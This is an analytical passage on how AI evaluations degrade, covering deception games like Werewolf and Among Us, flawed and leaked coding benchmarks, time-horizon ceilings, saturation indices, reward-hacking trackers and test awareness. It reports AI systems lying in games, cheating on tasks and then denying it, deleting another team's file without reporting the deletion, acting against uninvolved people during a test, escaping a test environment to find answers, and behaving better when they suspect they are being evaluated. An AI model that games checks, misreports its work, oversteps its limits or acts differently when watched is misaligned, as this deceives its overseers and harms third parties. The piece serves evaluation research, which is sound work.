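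Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports two games that show the same dependence on the opposing villagers. Grok 4 played a werewolf in both, with a forceful style. In one game, a seer played by GPT-OSS-120B correctly exposed Grok 4, which replied that it was the real seer and that its accuser was the werewolf. The remaining villager believed Grok 4, and the werewolves won. In the other game, Grok 4's style gave it away. The villagers, all copies of Qwen3-235B, noticed that Grok 4 and its partner always defended each other and had voted as a pair, and they eliminated both.

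Foaster gives each model separate Elo ratings as werewolf and as villager, so readers can see in which role its play has changed, but this does not keep the scale constant over time. Plomecka and colleagues try to do that by anchoring their ratings to the average of models that have stayed the same. GPT-5.5 still fell from 310.6 to 283.6 points between the first release and the November release. New opponents may have exposed weaknesses that earlier ones did not, though the organisers also moved eight of the original 23 models to an updated harness.

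### Scoring statements instead of wins

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by scoring each statement for honesty. This was easy in the old AIWolf protocol, but with ordinary language someone has to decide what counts as deceptive, and that decision strongly affects the results.

In *WOLF*, the speaker privately reports after each public statement whether the statement was deceptive and chooses a type of deception: omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. Every other player judges the statement without seeing that report. Agarwal and colleagues can therefore measure lying and lie detection separately, which they couldn't do from a win rate.

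The labels were a poor measure of lying. Werewolves called 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76 per cent), but villagers, who had nothing to hide, said the same of 107 of their 150 (71 per cent). Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers reported hedging and cautious omissions as deception. The abstract gives the werewolves' rate as 31 per cent, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

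The high base rate also affects the results for detection. Agarwal and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the statements players flagged were deceptive by the speaker's own account. But 1,228 of the 1,711 judgements in their table, also 72 per cent, concerned statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive. A player who flagged everything would therefore have matched the reported precision and caught every deceptive statement. The counts in the table give a higher precision of 77 per cent (702/915), which is slightly better than flagging everything. The players' suspicion scores were also only slightly better than chance, ranking a deceptive statement above an honest one 55 to 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50.

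The breakdown by type contradicts one of the paper's conclusions. Agarwal and colleagues write that players catch outright fabrications more reliably than subtle omissions, but their figures point the other way:

| Speaker's label | Statements | Share of observers who flagged it, % |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 426 | 51.4 |
| Omission | 129 | 57.5 |
| Distortion | 76 | 35.5 |
| Misdirection | 51 | 45.5 |
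| Fabrication | 28 | 40.1 |

Observers flagged fabrications less often than honest statements, but with only 28 fabrications, this is weak evidence that bold lies work.

A stricter method uses a judge who knows the facts. Several groups have applied this method, or something close to it, to Among Us. Most players in the game are crewmates with simple tasks to finish, and a few are impostors who pretend to be crewmates and kill the real ones. At meetings, the players discuss their suspicions and vote to eject someone. In 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built a text-based sandbox from the game to study deception. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), they looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activations, partly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations.

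*Telling FIBS* (2026) drew 6,464 meeting statements from that sandbox and labelled each one twice. One label records the player's side. The other comes from a language model that knows what the player knew and decides whether the statement was false. The judge assessed each statement in two passes, and the researchers kept only those on which both passes agreed. This gives four groups:

| | Honest statement | False statement |
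|---|---|---|
| Crewmate | Ordinary honest play | Lies written on instruction |
| Impostor | Truth from a player with something to hide | Ordinary lies |

The two mixed groups are the useful ones, because a probe that only recognises impostors would wrongly flag the honest statements in the second row. Crewmates rarely lied unprompted, so the researchers produced all 1,616 statements in the crewmates' false group by replaying the situation and telling the model to assert a particular falsehood. Crewmates who rarely lie are much more believable than the villagers *WOLF* describes, and the difference probably comes from how each study defines a lie.

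Under that definition, the researchers discarded statements that the judge found misleading but not false. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models played a text version of Among Us, and *Lies We Can See* reports that they deceived mostly by equivocating, not by lying outright. An impostor who answers "I was moving around, like everyone else" has misled the crew without saying anything false. Strict labels therefore give clean data about outright lies, which are the less common kind of deception. *WOLF*'s broad labels include equivocation, but also a great deal of innocent caution.

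Private reasoning can help with the cases in between. Foaster pairs every public statement with the model's private thoughts, and in some games records how each player intends to vote before and after the statement. In one game Kimi-K2, playing a werewolf, named the player the werewolves had attacked, which an ordinary villager could not have known. When the others challenged it, it claimed to be the witch, a role that learns the target. It wrote in its private notes that the claim would account for the slip and that the real witch might stay silent to avoid exposure. The notes leave little doubt that it meant to deceive. The method works less well when a model does not write down why it says something.

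### Capability and inclination

The strongest reason to doubt Werewolf as a safety test is that the game permits lying. All the players have agreed to the rules, and the werewolves are instructed to win, so a model that lies well is following instructions. Its score is evidence of how well it can deceive when asked, but not of whether it would mislead a user who expects the truth.

Safety researchers still have reasons to measure capability. If a model can keep a false story consistent through days of questioning, its developer cannot argue that it is too clumsy to deceive anyone. Patel describes a game in which GPT-6 Astra led the evil team as the Demon, the player the good team has to execute. A team-mate suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did, the good players executed the team-mate, and another player's power then confirmed that he had been evil. The Demon became the most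 trusted player at the table and won. This takes planning, coordination and a good idea of what other players will infer, all of which could help a deceptive agent outside the game.

A poor result is much less informative, because a model may score low either by lying badly or by seldom trying to lie. A model that lies whenever the situation calls for it and succeeds 40 per cent of the time deceives the other players as often as one that lies in half of those situations and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The second model is better at deception, and a different prompt or some further training might make it lie every time. A game score can therefore show that a model has at least a certain level of skill under those rules, but it cannot set an upper limit on that skill.

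Even the highest scores are poor evidence of how well a model would deceive people. Most of these benchmarks test whether models deceive other models, and the players in *WOLF* were barely better than chance at spotting deception. People may be harder to fool, or they may be easier to fool because they don't read every statement as a possible move in a game.

### Does skill in games carry over?

The obvious way to check whether deception in social-deduction games predicts deception elsewhere would be to test the same models in both settings. MASK, a 2025 honesty benchmark, would suit this purpose because it separates lying from being wrong by comparing a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs it otherwise appears to hold. No published study seems to have compared models' Werewolf results with their scores on MASK or a similar test, so the link remains a plausible guess.

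Two findings give some reason to expect a weak relationship. Agarwal and colleagues summarise MASK as finding that larger models were not necessarily more honest. *Lies We Can See* cites a 2023 study of a game called Hoodwinked in which stronger models deceived more effectively, mainly because they argued more persuasively. If both findings hold for current models, skill at deception grows with general ability, but honesty does not necessarily grow with it.

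The comparison would need more than a handful of models, because even with ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers would also have to allow for general ability, which could raise a model's score on both tests and create a correlation unrelated to deception. Using only the results from the deceptive roles would help, since the overall rating includes skill at detecting lies.

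There is better evidence on whether skill transfers from one game to another. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three social games, first on examples and then by rewarding wins. Its win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 33 to 81 per cent on those games, and from 39 to 54 per cent on three games it had not trained on. Better prompts alone added only about 6 percentage points on the training games.

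Some of the skill is therefore general, but most of the gain did not carry over. The model gained 48 points on the familiar games and 15 on the new ones. The new games were still social games with hidden roles or shared goals, which makes them much closer to the training games than a customer-service chat or a coding task would be. The experiment also measured wins, which depend on cooperation and deduction as well as lying. It was not designed to test whether the trained model became less honest outside the games, and it gives no reason to think so.

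### Refusals and published games

Safety training could make a deception benchmark age unusually, with scores falling as models get better at lying. In the formula above, a developer who trains a model to be more honest may reduce a, the share of lies it attempts, while s, the share of those lies that succeed, continues to rise with general ability. If a falls from 1 to 0.6 and s rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model's leaderboard score drops from 0.50 to 0.42, even though its lies succeed more often.

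The harness can add to the effect. If a model refuses to lie and its response fails Game Arena's format check, the model forfeits its turn and the refusal is recorded as weak play.

It is not clear that models' inclinations, such as a reluctance to deceive, often lower their scores at present. Liang (2026), in *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, ran 30 games of a battle royale in which the last survivor wins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling others where it was, while Grok 4.1 Fast won most often. Claude's inclinations may have lowered its score, but its behaviour could also have been bad strategy. In Blood on the Clocktower, Claude Opus 4.6 won 68 per cent of its games on the good team and 42 per cent on the evil team, according to Clocktower Radio. This gap may not reflect a particular reluctance to deceive, since GPT-5.4 has the same gap of 26 points and MiMo-V2.5-Pro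 has a larger one.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 was willing to deceive in one of Patel's games. One of its evil players stood to inherit the Demon's role, so it joined the village in voting the Demon out. It also persuaded the village that, if the game continued, they should next execute a player who was actually good and whose death would win the game for evil. Organisers could count refusals in the transcripts and report them separately from failed lies, which would show whether a low score reflects unwillingness to deceive or lack of skill at it.

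Published games are a slower threat, because a model can learn a repertoire of moves from them. Bailis and colleagues listed resistance to data contamination among the advantages of this kind of benchmark, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the complexity of games rules out rote memorisation. They are right that no answer key exists, since the best thing to say depends on what everyone else has said. But strategy guides for human players already discuss standard moves, such as a werewolf's claim to be the real seer, and benchmark publishers now add thousands of worked examples. Game Arena releases full game records, *WOLF* releases its prompts and logs, and Foaster publishes annotated examples of successful bluffs, including the private reasoning behind them.

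Such material may help villagers as much as werewolves, because a model that has read about the false seer claim can both make it and recognise it. If the two effects balance, win rates will not change, so the leaderboard will not show that players are relying more on known patterns and less on working out a lie for themselves. The training gains that He and colleagues measured suggest how much practice on particular games can help, although they trained for those games deliberately.

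Changing the rules can show how much a model relies on habit. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who wins if the other players vote the Jester out. In ordinary Werewolf, a werewolf benefits when the village turns on anyone else, so joining in against a suspicious player is nearly always sensible. In the new version, joining in can lose the game, because the suspicious player may be the Jester. Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 60 to 70 per cent of the time and the werewolves never more than 20 per cent. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60 to 70 per cent of their games.

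Mittal argues that models can do well at the usual game without considering what each opponent wants, because every clue points to a single hidden side. The results fit that explanation, but they could also reflect the extra difficulty of playing against two rival sides. All three models are also much older than GPT-6 Astra, which might adapt more easily. A fairer test would have the same current models play both the ordinary game and the Jester version, and would include an unfamiliar rule that doesn't make the game harder.

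## What the contest record implies for tests of AI agents

Most current tests of AI agents have no opponents. The agent gets a task, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice computer network, and software or a person checks the result. These tests avoid the difficulties of opponent pools and ratings, but their scores still age, mostly for reasons that also apply to poker and Werewolf contests.

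### Flawed and leaked coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of coding agents after OpenAI published it in August 2024. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a real problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. Three experts reviewed every task before publication.

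OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so the company checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. Some tests accepted only one particular solution. For example, one task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

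About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 per cent, are faulty. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the record. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month improvement. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the name of a required parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI describes only that case in detail, so it is uncertain how many passes came from memory.

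To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or original fixes. Gemini did so for one task after seeing only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the answers, but it does not measure how much that raised their scores.

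The tests were also too lenient. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed. If that share applied to a model scoring 60 per cent, maintainers would accept its changes for only about 30 per cent of the tasks. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Because the tests err in both directions, a SWE-bench Verified score could be too high or too low. Neither fault would show up in a standard error, just as a poker organiser's mistake in setting the blinds could not.

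Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built its benchmark FrontierCode to assess whether a project's maintainer would merge a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, including whether the change follows the project's conventions.

Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model at the June launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 per cent on the hardest tasks, which left much room for improvement. However, reasonable people disagree about quality, so using maintainers' criteria raises the same difficulty as using the Werewolf judges. METR had to adjust its own figures because maintainers' decisions were inconsistent.

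### Ceilings and the cost of raising them

METR measures a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This scale has no fixed maximum, but the tasks behind it are limited in length. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report.

By March 2026 that limit had become a serious problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the range is 12.5 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the measurement could not distinguish a model from one released more than a year later.

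The range is so wide because the method needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose a test has only ten tasks near a model's limit and the model solves five. The standard error of that success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or 16 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could easily be 30 or 70 per cent. Adding hundreds of short tasks that the model always solves would barely narrow the range.

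METR responded with an updated task set, used in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If horizons double every four months, a suite whose longest tasks are four times a model's horizon has room for only eight months of progress. Replacing it would also take a lot of work. Having two people each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work before anyone tested a model.

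Tasks that require judgement leave more room for scores to rise. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, these tests depend on human judges, which makes them slower and harder to repeat.

The time scale measures difficulty unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Estimates of the rate of progress are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler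 found that varying the assumptions about how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Even an accurate horizon on test tasks may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with data from inside two companies, at an 80 per cent success rate. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a separate index of model ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. It is plausible that horizons are longer on benchmarks, because company work is messier than a task with a clear check.

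A new test can also reach its ceiling before the public hears of it. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), about Zero Energy, a practice network that has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. These results separate the old model from the two new ones but cannot show which new one is better.

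### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this problem is. They examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found signs of saturation in 29, with higher rates among older ones. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

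S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, SE, and close to 0 when the gap is large. One would normally calculate the standard error from the number of tasks in the benchmark, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't look perfectly precise.

The choice between √n and n can move a benchmark from one saturation category to another. Take a benchmark with 500 tasks, a best score of 81 per cent and a fifth-best of 78. With √n, the standard error of the gap is 12 points, R is 0.25 and S is 0.94, which is very high saturation. With n, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 1.18 and S is 0.25, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change, only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order changed little. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than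 the total of 29.

The index is also high when the top models cluster at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. By that definition, the 2012 limit poker event looks saturated rather than stagnant, because its entrants were converging on an equilibrium that nobody could improve on.

The study found that benchmarks curated by experts held up better, while keeping the test data private made little difference. The second finding seems to contradict the experience of general game playing, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the question. Secrecy also protects only against leaked answers, so a model that has become better at the task will saturate a private test too.

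### Scores won by cheating

An agent can sometimes satisfy a test's check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often this happens. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

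| Model | Runs with cheating, % | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | InternetUA |

Four of these rates come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but the order near the top is less certain. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, so a single scenario could explain the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Repeating that scenario would not make the order more certain, just as repeating one sequence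 of cards did not help the poker organisers in 2016.

The table also lacks a trivial baseline. An agent that did nothing would rank first, with a cheating rate of 0 per cent. Cheating rates are much more informative when reported with the share of tasks each agent completed honestly.

Testers cannot count cheats simply by asking the agents. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat, and software automatically detects when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count of the planted cheats, much as the AIWolf server's record of each seer's results did for lies, but an agent may find other ways to cheat.

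Testing agents one at a time may also understate how often they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents rarely cheated alone but 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the check. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A low rate of cheating among agents tested alone is therefore weak evidence about how a team will behave. Because agents that can see one another's work are not independent observations, the usual standard error would also make a team's result look too precise.

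### Models that recognise the test

A newer threat to scores is test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against people uninvolved in the test. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. AISI then investigated the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits set for it.

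*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar temptation. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Three later models from Anthropic, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1 per cent or less. But these later models also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs.

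Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, p its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and q its rate in the others. The measured rate is

ap + (1 − a)q.

Suppose an old model never recognises the test and misbehaves in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor recognises the test in 95 per cent of runs and never misbehaves in those, but still misbehaves in 60 per cent of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.05 × 60, or 3 per cent, a twentyfold improvement, even though it behaves no better than the old model when it does not recognise a test.

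These numbers are invented, and better training could explain much of the real decline. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. The scenarios cannot establish the cause. Comparing runs in which a model is suspicious with runs in which it isn't would not fully establish it either, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways.

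Awareness can also raise a score. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that believes no real people are involved may take actions it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore distinguish between suspecting a simulation, which may make a model look worse than it is, and suspecting an alignment test, which may make it look better.

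A low rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 never reached the most serious stage, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further.

Testers also cannot replace these scenarios with a questionnaire. In AISI's related experiments, most of the models often continued an action after they had said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. Poker researchers had a milder version of this problem, because a model that picks the right action in a written quiz may still play badly over a whole match.

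### Having models write the player

Some researchers have returned to the format of the old contests by asking language models to write game-playing programs rather than play the games directly. In *Husky Hold'em Bench* (2025), models write poker programs in Python under time and memory limits, and the programs play one another. Claude Sonnet 4 led the first published results.

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to six games and several rounds. After each round, a model can study the match logs, write itself notes and revise its program. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments, or 25,200 rounds. The best models lost every round against programs by expert human programmers, and the models' code grew messier as the tournaments went on. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do much better, but the human programs can serve as fixed opponents for testing them.

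This format solves several measurement problems. A finished program takes little compute to run, so organisers can play enough hands to separate close rivals. They can keep every entry for comparison with later ones, even if the model that wrote it is no longer available. They could also query the program for its action with every possible hand, which makes a worst-case test like Local Best Response practical. However, the format supports a narrower claim, because a good result shows that a model can write a strong player, though the model itself may not bluff or negotiate well.

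### Contest practices and their costs

The easiest useful practice is to keep old agents and trivial baselines for comparison. GPT-4 did worse at poker than the program that always folds, and Slumbot is still in use eight years after its contest ended. AISI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is a good current example, because without that comparison the near-perfect scores could have meant that the test was easy. The main difficulty is that a provider may withdraw or change a commercial model, so a model with openly available weights is a safer choice for long-term comparisons.

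Error bars take almost no extra work once the runs are finished. Publishing logs is riskier, because logs reveal the tasks to anyone training a model. The poker organisers could release everything, since the next match used new cards. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks cannot do the same, and Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason. Sharing the logs with a few outside reviewers is a reasonable compromise. AISI did this when it gave METR access to the transcripts of its July incident.

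Searching for the worst case is expensive, but average scores alone reveal too little, as Local Best Response showed for the leading poker programs. Gray Swan pays people to attack models in public competitions and has awarded more than $1 million in prizes. In its November 2026 event, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. The most resistant model's safeguards failed in 0.3 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 against that model would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Gray Swan's tracker of cheating does not yet include a comparable search. It measures how often agents cheat in ordinary tasks, not how easily someone could induce them to cheat.

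Fresh, unpublished tasks protected general game playing from memorised answers, and OpenAI now recommends privately written tasks for coding. Such tasks require continual spending, and outsiders cannot check them for the kinds of faults that OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench Verified. Organisers can reduce the risk of undetected faults by publishing each set of tasks when they retire it.

Ablations are too rare. Diplomacy researchers learned more from a shared tactical module and from games without messages than from any leaderboard. For coding agents, the harness is the obvious part to vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026, and a model's scores before and after that date may differ for this reason alone. Running the same model on both versions would measure the effect. The number of versions to test grows quickly with the number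 of parts. Removing five parts one at a time takes six versions of a system, including the full one, while testing every combination takes 32. Vaid's experiments on cheating are a good example of a simple ablation, since some of them changed only the label showing agents whether a cheat had succeeded.

Budgets need to be set more carefully than they were in the poker contest, where the limits ended up excluding the best methods. With no limit, however, scores reflect spending. Reporting results at several budgets would avoid both problems but would require more runs. Budgets affect safety tests too. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working text, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that it might have misbehaved more often in longer runs.

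The contests show only what happens without a rule for retiring a test. The poker organisers dropped the limit events when interest and ideas ran out, and nobody appears to have announced the end of the series. SWE-bench Verified had no such rule either. OpenAI selected its tasks, competed on it and then decided when to stop using it. The audit supports that decision, but it would have been easier to trust if it had followed a rule set in advance.

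Organisers could, for example, promise to stop ranking the leading models once the top five stay within two standard errors of one another for six months, or once an audit finds faults in more than a tenth of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified would have met the second condition, with faults in at least 16 per cent of its tasks. Retiring a test interrupts the record, so organisers should run some of the same models on both the old and new tests before they switch.

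### Where games are a poor guide

A poker server rejects illegal bets and counts the chips itself, so a program can win only by playing poker. A coding agent often runs on the same computer as the software that checks its work, and may be able to access that software or look for the answers elsewhere. InternetUA describes an incident in July 2026 in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Accurate tests of agents therefore depend on computer security, which was hardly a concern in the poker contest.

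Games also have a fixed goal. Observers will always agree on who has more chips, but they may disagree about whether an agent cheated. The agent that deleted another team's file did free up space, as instructed. Calling this cheating depends on an unstated expectation that the agent would leave other people's work alone. Testers have to write down such expectations before they can count violations, and two careful teams could reach different violation rates for the same model.

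In a contest, opponents make the test harder without any work by the organisers. A set of coding tasks stays as hard as it was when it was published, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. *CodeClash* avoids that work by having models compete against each other, but few jobs people want agents to do have a natural opponent.

The largest difference is that people use an agent test to predict behaviour elsewhere, while a poker match is itself the activity that the contest measures. A poker program built from fixed rules or a stored strategy also plays the same way whether or not researchers are watching. If an agent behaves differently because it recognises the test, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested, rather than how it behaves elsewhere.

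More realistic tests help only up to a point, because some models treat even ordinary use as a possible simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's output describes its surroundings as unreal. Good behaviour is less reliable evidence when the model has identified the situation as a test.
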